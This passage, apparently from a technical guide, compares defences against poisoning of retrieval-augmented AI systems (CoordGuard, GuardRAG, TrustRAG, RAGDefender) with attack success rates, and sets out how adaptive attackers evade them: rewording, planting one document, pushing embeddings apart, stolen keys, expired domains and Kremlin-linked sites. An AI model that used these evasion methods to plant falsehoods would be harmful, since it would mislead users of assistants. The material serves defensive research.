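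In the iPhone example, however, A, B and C give 15 April 2015 and D and E give 31 March 2016, so the false date wins the vote three to two. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that robust answers are possible only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. They expect malicious passages to be few in web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This assumption is reasonable for a popular question but not for a data void.

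ReliabilityRAG has a similar weakness. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it uses a language model trained to recognise contradictions, then looks for the largest set of passages that do not contradict one another. A, B and C contradict D and E but not one another, so they are the largest such set.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* tested both methods on answers of only a few words, for which its versions of the two methods gave identical results. When the system retrieved at least one planted passage, voting reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 57.6% to 51.2%. Voting also lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack. It worked fairly well against one planted passage in the top five, with an ASR of 22.8%, but the ASR rose to 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two planted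 passages can outvote the other three if those three give different answers or none at all.

### CoordGuard step by step

CoordGuard, the method that the same researchers propose, treats close agreement as a possible warning sign instead of a reason for trust. It doesn't need the correct answer or any extra calls to the answering model, and it takes about 33 milliseconds per question. It has five steps:

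1. Weight each pair's similarity by how well the passages match the question.
2. Normalise the ten weighted values, so that the same cut-off suits different questions.
3. Link each pair whose normalised value exceeds 1, and treat connected passages as a group.
4. Score each group.
5. Remove the group with the highest score, either always or only if the score passes a threshold.

For passages i and j and question q, the weighted similarity is:

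w(i, j) = cos(i, j) × min(cos(q, i), cos(q, j))

Taking the lower of the two question similarities means that both passages must match the question. Two nearly identical bread recipes would get a low weight in a search about phones. The normalised value is:

z(i, j) = (w(i, j) − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the ten values from their median. One extreme pair can inflate a standard deviation but hardly affects the MAD.

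Here are the calculations for the iPhone passages, using their earlier question similarities (0.91, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.82) and made-up similarities between passages. The median of the weighted values is 0.660 and the MAD is 0.090:

| Pair | Similarity | Lower question similarity | Weighted | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.883 | 2.48 |
| A–C | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.818 | 1.76 |
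| B–C | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.810 | 1.67 |
| A–D | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.739 | 0.88 |
| B–D | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.664 | 0.04 |
| D–E | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.656 | −0.04 |
| C–D | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.638 | −0.24 |
| A–E | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.574 | −0.95 |
| B–E | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.566 | −1.05 |
| C–E | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.558 | −1.14 |

Only the three pairs among A, B and C exceed 1, so these passages form the only group. Its score is the average similarity within the group, times the average similarity to the question, times the natural logarithm of one plus the group's size:

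score = 0.94 × 0.90 × ln 4 = 1.17

CoordGuard removes A, B and C, and the model answers from D and E. D, the agency's report, was nearly removed too, because A–D scored 0.88. The researchers also tested a cut-off of 0.5, at which D would have been grouped with the false stories and removed.

Because the cut-off is relative, CoordGuard finds a group in almost any retrieved set. Unless there are ties, five of the ten pairs always lie more than one MAD from the median, so at least one pair exceeds the cut-off unless all five are below the median. In the tests, CoordGuard found a group for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of ordinary ones. If it always removes the group, it discards an average of about 2.5 of the five passages.

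### Fewer successful attacks, fewer correct answers

These are the main results for Natural Questions, with ASR measured only on questions for which a planted passage reached the top five. The encoder for the check can differ from the retriever's own, which was Contriever:

| Setting | Accuracy without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Always remove the group, e5 encoder | 19.2% | 16.7% |
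| Always remove the group, Contriever encoder | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| Remove if the score is in the top 20% for benign questions, Contriever | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Remove if in the top 10%, Contriever | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Remove if in the top 5%, Contriever | 33.0% | 44.4% |

The strongest setting prevents most successful attacks but loses about two fifths of the correct answers to ordinary questions. In 80% of the cases where accuracy fell, the answer depended on a single source, and the passages supporting that answer formed the group that CoordGuard removed. Near-duplicates explained only 1% of these cases, so removing duplicates beforehand would not prevent the loss. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the ASR fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, while accuracy without an attack fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

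CoordGuard reduces ASR by removing the right passages, not just by removing many. Removing the same number of passages at random gave an ASR of 46.9%, compared with 13.8% for CoordGuard on the same questions. A perfect filter that removed exactly the planted passages would still have left 6.8%, because the model sometimes gives the attacker's wrong answer without them.

To separate the effect of the number of planted passages from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers held each question and its honest evidence fixed and varied only that number:

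| Planted passages | ASR, no defence | ASR, group always removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | Not reported |
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

CoordGuard is weakest against a single planted passage, which the paper attributes to a lone passage joining no group. This explanation is incomplete, because the ASR still fell by more than half. The planted passage must often have been grouped with legitimate passages and removed with them.

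In these tests, the researchers added the planted passages directly to 50 candidates from a keyword search, so the attacker did not have to get them through that search. When they put the passages in the corpus itself, at least one reached the top five for only 76.6% of questions, and planted passages formed a majority for 19.9%. For questions where at least one reached the top five, the ASR without a defence was still 51.3%. Always removing the group reduced it to 17.8%, with the same 19.2% accuracy on ordinary questions. The top-20% threshold reduced the ASR to 33.3% and kept accuracy at 29.1%, while voting had a higher ASR (41.7%) and lower accuracy (21.6%).

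The answering models had only seven to nine billion parameters. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 and the newer Qwen3.5, but they don't show how often a leading assistant would be misled.

### Setting the threshold from benign questions

An operator usually has plenty of ordinary questions but few confirmed attacks, so a threshold that needs only the former is practical. The researchers ran CoordGuard on 500 benign questions and kept the highest group score for each. When a new question arrives, the program counts how many of those scores are at least as high as the new one and calculates:

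p = (1 + count) / (500 + 1)

The program removes the group if p is at most a chosen limit α. Suppose 24 of the benign scores are 1.17 or higher. Then p is 25/501, or 0.0499, and at α = 0.05 the program removes A, B and C. If 25 were that high, p would be 0.0519 and the program would keep them.

If the new question is benign and comes from the same mix as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 501. The chance that it falls in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores. In the tests, the program removed a group for 5.4% of benign questions at α = 0.05, 9.6% at 0.10 and 20.6% at 0.20.

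The limit controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many attacks are caught. At α = 0.10, CoordGuard acted on 51% of attacked questions. The attack success rate was 32.5%, and accuracy without an attack was 30.8%. CoordGuard can't do much better because legitimate passages about the same event also form tight groups. Across seven encoders, the probability that an attacked question scored higher than a benign one ranged from 0.657 to 0.740, where 0.5 is chance.

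The operator has to repeat the calibration after changing the retriever, the encoder, the corpus or the number of passages. Calibrating on questions from an internal help desk would give a poor threshold for a news assistant, since many outlets may report one event in similar terms. If the passages retrieved for some calibration questions already include a campaign's content, the high scores for those questions will make the threshold too lenient.

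The right threshold depends on the share of questions that attackers reach. With the e5 encoder, always removing the group prevents the attacker's answer for about 41 of every 100 attacked questions but loses about 14 correct answers per 100 ordinary questions. If preventing one false answer is worth losing one correct answer, this is worthwhile only when at least 25% of all questions are under attack. The top-20% threshold prevents 24.5 false answers and loses about 1.3 correct ones per 100 questions of each kind, so its break-even point is 5%. If a planted answer does ten times as much harm as a lost correct one, the break-even points fall to 3.2% and 0.5%. Most general assistants probably see attacks on a far smaller share of questions, so they need a high threshold or should use the check only for sensitive topics.

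### Attacks adapted to CoordGuard

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* tested several ways to make the planted group less conspicuous. These results are for always removing the group, from tests with somewhat different set-ups:

| Change to the planted passages | ASR, no defence | ASR with CoordGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker coordination between the passages | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| A different supporting argument in each passage | 67.8% | 14.4% |
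| Chosen from several drafts for a low group score | 58.8% | 21.9% |
| Chosen for a low score and for misleading the model | 74% | 22.5% |

Giving each passage its own argument strengthened the attack on an undefended system, but it didn't help against CoordGuard. The passages were still about the same question, so their embeddings stayed close together. Simple paraphrasing made the passages easier to detect. Choosing among drafts lowered the average group score only from 0.86 to 0.81.

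Even that small drop matters with a strict threshold, so the settings that disrupt ordinary users least are also the easiest to evade. At the top-5% setting, choosing drafts with low scores reduced the share of attacked questions on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13%, and the ASR was 50.5%.

An attacker can also try to fill the whole retrieved set. With five planted passages competing for five places, CoordGuard reduced the ASR only from 55.7% to 38.3%. The researchers did not test an attacker who optimises the text against the retriever, the check and the model together. In its developers' own tests, the CleanBase scanner missed nearly all planted texts that had been optimised against its encoder. The ASRs in the table are therefore probably not the worst case.

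### GuardRAG

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, also remove one suspicious group, but they start with more passages and require a larger group:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, keep only the higher-ranked one.
2. Start with each remaining passage in a group of its own, and keep merging the two closest groups until the average distance between them exceeds a cut-off. This is called hierarchical clustering.
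3. Score every group of at least three passages by its relevance to the question, size and compactness, and remove the one with the highest score.

The program sets the cut-off separately for each question. It finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places the cut-off in the middle of the largest gap. One test question asked which title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted passages called him the "World's Best Defender" instead of the best goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances were between 0.319 and 0.362, and the next smallest was 0.611. The cut-off was therefore 0.486, and the program grouped and removed exactly the five planted passages.

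Jiao and colleagues also cap the cut-off so that the program doesn't group passages too readily. They retrieved ten passages for each of 300 benign questions, found that the average distance between passages was 0.877, and set the cap at 0.8 times that, or 0.702. If the cut-off for a question is above the cap, the program groups nothing. Like CoordGuard's calibration, this requires no examples of known attacks. But the factor of 0.8 is a judgement, and the cap doesn't fix the false-alarm rate in advance.

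A question about Macungie, Pennsylvania, shows how the method can fail. Five planted passages put the town in Montgomery County, and four honest ones correctly put it in Lehigh County. With the cut-off at 0.697, just below the cap, the program merged all nine into one group and removed them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still gave the right county, presumably from memory.

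With five planted passages per question from the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, the average ASR across six models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The models included GPT-5, for which the rates were 0%, 0% and 6%. Jiao and colleagues also compared defences for GPT-4o, giving each the same ten passages:

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
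| None | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 46% | 37% | 40% |
| GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% |

Voting did worse than no defence in four of the six comparisons. Each collection contributed only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but GuardRAG's lead is large.

Jiao and colleagues then tried two adapted attacks. In the first, the attacker split the five planted passages into two groups, of three and two, with different content. This hardly helped, as GuardRAG still reduced the ASR from 76% to 6%. In the second, a stronger attacker who knew the defence generated 15 drafts and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less tightly grouped. The check then removed only 72% of the planted passages and reduced the ASR from 77% to 23%.

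GuardRAG also removes honest passages that agree with each other. On unmodified benign results, the system answered 90% of questions correctly. Accuracy stayed at 90% when the researchers added near-identical copies of correct passages, because the first stage removed the copies. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72%, and GuardRAG removed an average of 3.56 passages per question as a suspicious group. A similar loss is likely wherever several publishers report the same fact in their own words.

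The duplicate step may also protect an attacker who doesn't vary the wording. If someone plants five identical passages, GuardRAG discards four and keeps the highest-ranked one. That one passage can't form a group of three, so it will probably reach the model.

### TrustRAG and RAGDefender

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines clustering with the model's own knowledge. It splits the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, and treats the denser cluster as suspect. If the passages in that cluster share little wording, TrustRAG keeps them, since the cluster may contain one planted passage among genuine ones. The model then writes what it can about the question without the passages, compares this with the remaining passages and discards whatever conflicts.

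These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions:

| Planted share of retrieved passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

When every retrieved passage was planted, TrustRAG with both stages still answered 83% of the questions correctly. With no honest passages available, those answers must have come mostly from the model's memory, and the model could answer 70% of the questions without any passages. In the CoordGuard tests, a different model could answer only 15.5% that way, and TrustRAG performed much worse. Adding the knowledge stage reduced the ASR only from 31.3% to 27.0%, and lowered accuracy without an attack from 29.9% to 21.7%. TrustRAG therefore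 works best for questions that need retrieval least, and its second stage offers little protection for questions about events after the model's training.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which uses no model knowledge. RAGDefender first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and picks the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted; otherwise, it assumes that the smaller one is. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest. It then removes the estimated number of passages, choosing those that appear in the most similar pairs.

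When planted passages outnumbered legitimate ones four to one on Natural Questions, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 69%. Synonyms, paraphrases and a mix of evasion tactics raised the rate against RAGDefender on MS-MARCO to at most 13%.

These tests assume that the system retrieves at least one honest passage and that planted passages lie closer together than honest ones. The second assumption was easy to meet because each honest set contained one passage with the answer and several only loosely related to the question. On MS-MARCO, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among honest ones. If four news agencies report the iPhone's release and one blog contradicts them, the four honest reports may share most of the distinctive words, and RAGDefender could then remove all four and keep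 the blog. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points when there was no attack, but an operator should repeat that test on questions that several sources answer.

### Finding the right answer after removal

Removing the planted passages leaves the model with only the other retrieved passages. In the iPhone example, D and E both give the correct date. If D and E had been camera reviews, the model would have had to guess or decline to answer.

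For questions on which the attack had succeeded, CoordGuard's researchers recorded what happened after they removed the group:

| Answer | Group removed | Empty places refilled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.0% | 40.2% |
| Still the attacker's | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Another wrong answer | 60.8% | 50.1% |
| None | 6.0% | 1.4% |

The program refilled the empty places with the next most relevant passages from the keyword search. This nearly doubled the share of correct answers. It also raised accuracy from 14.5% to 27.9% on ordinary questions from which CoordGuard had removed honest passages.

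In these tests, the planted passages were only in the candidate pool, so the refill source was clean. When planted passages were in the corpus, relevance refill still gave 40.3% correct answers. But a question's own planted passages turned up again in about 75% of cases, so the program has to exclude everything it has just removed. When the researchers forced the removed passages back among the candidates, the attack succeeded for 75.9% of questions. Penalising candidates that resembled the removed group cut this to 9.7%. With a clean source, however, the penalty also excluded useful passages, and only 23.1% of answers were correct.

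GuardRAG's larger retrieved set has a similar benefit. In a HotpotQA test with three planted passages, retrieving five passages before clustering gave an ASR of 8% and an accuracy of 60%. Retrieving ten lowered the ASR to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%, because more legitimate evidence remained after the removal.

An operator can compromise by keeping one passage from each group, which matches the rule of counting copies as one source. In CoordGuard's tests, accuracy without an attack recovered from 19.2% to 27.7% with this approach, but the ASR rose to 48.8%. One planted passage is often enough to mislead the model, so an operator who keeps one should at least label it as the representative of a suspicious group and test whether the label affects the model's answers.

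## What careful attackers can still do

The checks described so far catch attackers who reuse wording, make the same argument in every text, plant several documents where one might be enough, or run all their sites from one server. An attacker who knows about a check can avoid the habit it detects. Operators therefore need to know how much doing so would raise the attacker's expenses or reduce the attack's chance of success.

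### Different wording

A filter based on shared words is the easiest to avoid. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* calls its sets of varied passages polymorphic Sybil groups. "Sybil" is a security term for one party that poses as many, and "polymorphic" means that the wording changes from passage to passage. Each group has six passages that support the same false answer. Unlike the word-overlap filter, an embedding filter caught most of the varied groups, but only at settings that also flagged honest passages on the same topic:

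| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Cosine similarity of 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Cosine similarity of 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Cosine similarity of 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The benchmark counts detections by group but false positives by pair, which makes the filter look better than it is. Six passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a group, and if pairs were independent, the chance of flagging six honest articles about one event would be:

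at 0.95: 1 − (1 − 0.018)^15 = 24%

at 0.90: 1 − (1 − 0.121)^15 = 86%

Similarities within a group tend to rise and fall together, so the real rates are probably lower. They would still be well above the percentages in the table.

The researchers also tried a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model can easily predict. It flagged 99.0% of the varied groups, but the researchers don't report its false-positive rate. Well-edited news is also easy to predict, so the filter may flag most legitimate pages too.

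Varied passages also misled the model more often. For each of 500 questions, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two filler.

| Model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| None | 38.2% | 30.8% |

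The attacker's gain came from a drop in refusals and other wrong answers, since the share of correct answers rose slightly. The researchers suggest that varied passages look like independent evidence, but the test can't rule out a simpler explanation. Six separate drafts give the attacker six chances to write a convincing passage, while six copies of one text give only one chance.

The 4.0% is also surprisingly low. In the PoisonedRAG tests, a single planted text among five succeeded for 44% to 54% of questions, although the scoring was more lenient. The near-sixfold difference comes from one model and one fixed mix of passages, so it may not hold elsewhere. With ordinary retrieval and varied planted passages, five models gave the attacker's answer to 15% to 22% of the benchmark's questions.

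### Different content

An attacker who wants to shift opinion can use varied, factually supported documents instead of repeating a false claim. Yang and colleagues wrote 588 short documents on 42 controversial topics, half for each side. Two people checked 252 of them and judged all 252 to be supported by their sources and clearly one-sided. Among 1,478 human-written documents on the same topics, six had a near-duplicate at a cosine similarity above 0.95. None of the 588 planted documents did, so a filter at that threshold would have removed only human-written text.

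The researchers scored each answer as +1 if it favoured the proposal in question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average is therefore the share of favourable answers minus the share of opposed ones. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 210 questions:

| Planted documents per topic | Planted share of the topic's debate documents | Average score, planted in favour | Average score, planted against |
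|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The score was +0.043 without planted documents. When seven favourable documents were planted, favourable answers outnumbered opposed ones by 37 percentage points, even though on average only 1.7 of the five passages that reached the model were planted. Fact-checkers would have found nothing wrong with the planted documents. An advocacy group would have had the same effect by openly publishing the same seven essays.

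Yang and colleagues propose limiting each side's share instead of looking for the attacker. A small classifier labels the top 20 passages, and the program picks two in favour, two against and one neutral. This lowered the score from +0.373 to +0.153, and adding an instruction to weigh both sides lowered it further, to +0.024. With the instruction alone, it was +0.256. Choosing dissimilar passages, which can still all take the same side, worked less well when the planted documents were against the proposal. It let slightly fewer of them through (0.90 of five, compared with 0.99), but the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the quota without the instruction.

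The quota depends on the classifier labelling each document's stance correctly. For a question about electronic voting machines, the classifier labelled two planted documents as opposed because they criticized online voting, but they did so to praise the machines. As a result, four of the five selected passages were planted. A quota also suits questions with a settled answer poorly. For a question about the iPhone SE's release date, it would reserve two places for passages that dispute the date, and an attacker could fill both.

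### One document

Clustering compares documents in pairs, so if an attacker plants only one document, there is no second planted document to match it with, whatever the encoder or threshold. Clustering may still remove a lone planted passage by accident if the passage closely resembles legitimate ones on the same question, as often happened in the CoordGuard tests.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared one planted PoisonedRAG text per question with five. For 100 questions from each collection, the system retrieved five passages and Llama 3 answered:

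| | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the attacker's claim | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Of these, one planted passage alone was enough | 57 | 96 | 60 | 91 |
| Of these, flagged by a score-gap check | 59 | 0 | 32 | 1 |

The second row comes from a follow-up test in which the researchers gave the model one planted passage at a time. Almost every successful attack could have worked with a single planted passage, so the others mainly gave the attacker more chances and pushed legitimate passages out of the retrieved set.

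The counts overstate the attacker's success. Even with nothing planted, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's claim. When one text was planted, a second model classified only 35 answers on HotpotQA and 42 on Natural Questions as endorsing the claim. It marked some answers as uncertain.

The score-gap check in the last row looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores. Dahal and Xiong set the threshold so that the check would flag about 1% of ordinary questions. Suppose one planted passage scores 0.95 and the genuine ones score 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78. The gap of 0.11 at the top stands out. If five planted passages score between 0.93 and 0.95, they take all five places in the results and leave no large gap.

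This check works well where clustering is weakest, so an operator has reason to run both. But PoisonedRAG texts score unusually high because they begin with the question. An attacker who leaves the question out may bring the score down to that of ordinary passages, though the system might then not retrieve the text. Dahal and Xiong tested only one and five planted texts, so their results don't show how well the check works against two or three.

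Several recent papers study attacks that use only one or two documents. *DenialRAG* (2026), *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) all limit the attacker to one document per question. *ToxicRAG* explains that an attacker may have only one opportunity to insert anything. *InceptionRAG* (2026) plants two documents in a retrieved set of ten and reports high success rates against every model it tested. Two documents are too few for CleanBase or GuardRAG, which act only on groups of at least three.

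An operator can still defend against a lone passage by comparing its claim with other evidence, including what the model learned in training. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with one planted text, an adapted version of TrustRAG reduced endorsed attacks from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions. It is unclear how much this defense harms ordinary users, because the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answers were correct for 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions.

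Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence backfired, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Operators who plan to label suspicious passages should therefore test the wording first.

Dahal and Xiong also tried planting text that leads to the false answer only when the model combines it with an honest passage. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with such text. It produced the attacker's answer in 27 of 311 attempts, but only seven of those needed both passages. With a larger model, none did, so this is a minor threat for now.

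### Different apparent sources

Counting copies as one source works only if the operator can tell that the sites are connected. The Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation, has planned sites that pass for reference works and research institutes. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files that Bloomberg reviewed, dated May 2023 to April 2026. Most carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they considered the files genuine because of their content and style, according to the Ukrainian translation on Головне в Україні.

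Some of these plans left traces that outsiders could check:

| Project | What the leaked files state | What outsiders have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| German reference site | 200,000 pages, with monthly targets for edited articles | No public confirmation, because the reports don't name the site |
| Armenian reference site | A copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian content on its most-read pages | Three wiki-style sites, since suspended by their host |
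| Sites shown in screenshots of the publishing system | A list of sites under common management | 42 of the sites existed, nearly all at one Russian IP address |

The three Armenian sites date from January 2026, and the proposal is dated 14 April. The sites may belong to an earlier stage of the project or to a separate one.

The 200,000 German pages are harder to classify. Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, says the pages had already been created, according to the planning document. Watson's *Une fuite révèle les plans de Poutine en Europe* relays a separate analysis of the leak by the German site t-online, which found that the servers were running and the Wikipedia copy had more than 200,000 pages. Both accounts rely on the agency's own documents, and the agency, as a contractor, had a motive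 to exaggerate its progress to its client.

The reports also give different targets. Bloomberg describes 100 articles a month edited for search engines, and t-online describes about 500 a month revised by hand for AI platforms. These may be two separate targets. Even at 500 a month, the agency would revise about 6,000 articles a year, or 3% of the site.

A near-duplicate search would find such a site easily, because almost every page matches one on Wikipedia, but an operator may dismiss it as a harmless mirror. Suppose someone replaces 20 consecutive words, about 3% of the text, in the middle of a 600-word article. With five-word shingles, the copy's Jaccard similarity to the original is 572/620, or 0.92. To find the change, the operator has to compare the copy with the original word by word and review what differs.

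The 42 sites were easy to connect because nearly all shared one address. A more careful operator could spread them across hosting companies, at a recurring cost for each site.

None of this shows that the plans changed what chatbots say. Lautman considers Russia's intent beyond dispute but calls the effectiveness of such operations an open question (*Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*).

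### Valid provenance

Someone who steals a news agency's private key can sign a forged report with a signature that passes every mathematical check. If the agency signs 99.9% of its reports and the thief signs every forgery, a valid signature multiplies the odds that a report is forged by 1/0.999, or about 1.001. The signature is therefore almost no evidence either way until the agency revokes the key.

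An attacker who steals an agency's signing key can forge reports that appear to come from the agency. The operator must check for revoked keys after ingestion as well as during it, because the system may have indexed a forgery before anyone discovered the theft. Trusted time-stamps then help separate the agency's reports from the attacker's. If the agency registers all its signatures in a transparency log, a signature without an entry is suspect. Attackers have had little reason to steal keys for this purpose, because so few publishers sign their text today.

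Buying an expired domain is simpler, and the study of image datasets showed how cheaply an attacker can do it. The new owner can get a genuine certificate, so the signature correctly identifies the domain as agency.example, even though someone else now owns it. A new key soon after a change of registration is a warning sign. Honest publishers replace keys too, but they can sign the new key with the old one, which the buyer of an expired domain can't do. If the new key isn't signed with the old one, the operator should treat the domain as a new publisher.

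Attackers can also sign their own falsehoods, as the gadget blog could sign passage A. An operator who discovers one falsehood can then find everything else signed with the same key, but an attacker can avoid this by using a new key for each document.

A false claim may also reach the corpus through a trusted publisher. According to the Ukrainian news site Fakty's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, a site calling itself the World Center for Strategic Studies rewrote material from respected research institutes and added conclusions that suited the Kremlin. It presented one study of Europe's energy situation as proof of a political and economic crisis in the EU, although the original drew no such conclusion. A reader who sees only the citation will credit the real institute. A signature on the rewritten article would identify the sham institute, but the operator would have to fetch the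 original study to find the added conclusion. Wikipedia editors who cited the Pravda network similarly put its claims on a trusted site, probably without knowing it.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone planted a disputed claim. Lautman describes a Ukrainian software engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured occupied Crimea as Russian. The engineer traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign and is used in thousands of other products. Lautman calls this part of Russia's manipulation but gives no evidence that Russia influenced the database. Natural Earth's stated policy of drawing borders according to who controls the territory is a more likely explanation. The case still shows how far one entry can spread through a trusted source. A thousand maps built on it would have accurate provenance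 but count as only one source on sovereignty.

### Does evasion make attacks less successful?

CleanBase's developers argue that an attacker who evades detection generally loses effectiveness. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker changes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of how shared wording affects an attack in *Divide and Doubt*. They built sets of planted passages with and without limits on how much wording the passages could share, then measured success with no defence and against two defences that use clustering (TrustRAG and the related SeCon-RAG). An attack counted as a success only if the answer contained the false claim and omitted the correct one.

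| | No limit on shared wording | Limited shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), no defence | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| ASR, average of the two clustering defences | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Retrieved planted passages that survived the filter | 42.9% | 90.5% |

Attackers who avoided shared words did less than two percentage points worse on an undefended system and 17 points better on a defended one. The claim that evasion makes an attack much less effective is therefore wrong for changes in wording.

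Varying the meaning of the passages is harder to judge because attackers can do it in different ways. Chen and colleagues' full attack also varied the passages' style and supporting arguments. On HotpotQA, it succeeded for 91% of questions without a defence, compared with 90% for ordinary PoisonedRAG texts. Against TrustRAG, it succeeded for 29.0%, compared with 2.3% for the ordinary texts. Varying the arguments didn't weaken the attack on the undefended system in CoordGuard's tests either.

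Pushing the passages' embeddings apart directly reduced the attack's success much more. In the CleanBase tests on Natural Questions, texts optimised this way evaded detection completely, but with CleanBase running they still succeeded less often than ordinary white-box texts (57% compared with 73%).

Chen and colleagues planted as many passages as the system retrieved, so the retrieved set often contained few honest ones. This probably explains why even the ordinary PoisonedRAG texts succeeded for at least 87% of questions against RAGDefender, which assumes that the set contains an honest passage. The varied texts' advantage was also less consistent on Natural Questions. In the black-box setting, they did better than ordinary texts in 18 comparisons and worse in nine.

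The number of planted documents matters most when there is no defence. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, planting one text instead of five reduced the number of successful attacks from 96 to 60. Chen and colleagues found a smaller drop across nine system set-ups, most of them defended, where the average attack success rate fell from 64.7% with five planted passages to 52.8% with two.

Against TrustRAG, the attacker seems to lose little or nothing by planting only one text. Among the HotpotQA answers that the judge could classify, about one in ten endorsed the false claim whether Dahal and Xiong had planted one text or five. On Natural Questions, the rate was about 9% with one text and 3% with five. That difference is uncertain because each sample contains fewer than 80 questions. But an attacker who expects a clustering defence has little reason to plant five similar passages.

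### What each check makes the attacker spend

Even a check that an attacker can evade may be worth running if evasion takes money, skill or time:

| Check | Cheapest way around it | What the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text hashes | Change one character in each copy | Almost nothing |
| Word overlap | Have a language model reword each copy | A few requests to the model and very little success |
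| Grouping by meaning | Vary the arguments, or plant one or two documents | More drafting, or lower success where no other defence is running |
| Score gap | Plant several documents, or match the question less closely | A higher risk of being grouped, or a lower place in the ranking |
| Traces of a common operator | Separate hosting, registration and design for every site | A recurring cost for each site, and constant care |
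| Tests for shared errors | Keep everything accurate except the chosen claim | Research for every page |
| Signature of a named publisher | Steal the key, or mislead the publisher's staff | A break-in, or a deception that a careful editor may catch |

Checks on wording mostly stop attackers who don't know about them. Checks on infrastructure are harder to evade because one mistake can connect every site, and archived pages may preserve that mistake for years, as happened with TigerWeb's logo. A state agency can afford separate hosting for 42 sites, but a small company promoting one product may not think it worth the money.

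The checks also reinforce each other. Planting a single text avoids clustering but makes the text easier to catch by its retrieval score. If the attacker plants several texts to hide that score, clustering may detect them. An attacker who wants to impersonate the news agency on its own site also needs the agency's signing key.

An attack takes the least effort on a subject that no one else covers. One ordinary page on a new domain can then rank first and reach the model without imitating another source or repeating the question. If the page's score stands out, that is weak evidence of an attack, because an honest page would also stand out if it were the only one on its subject.
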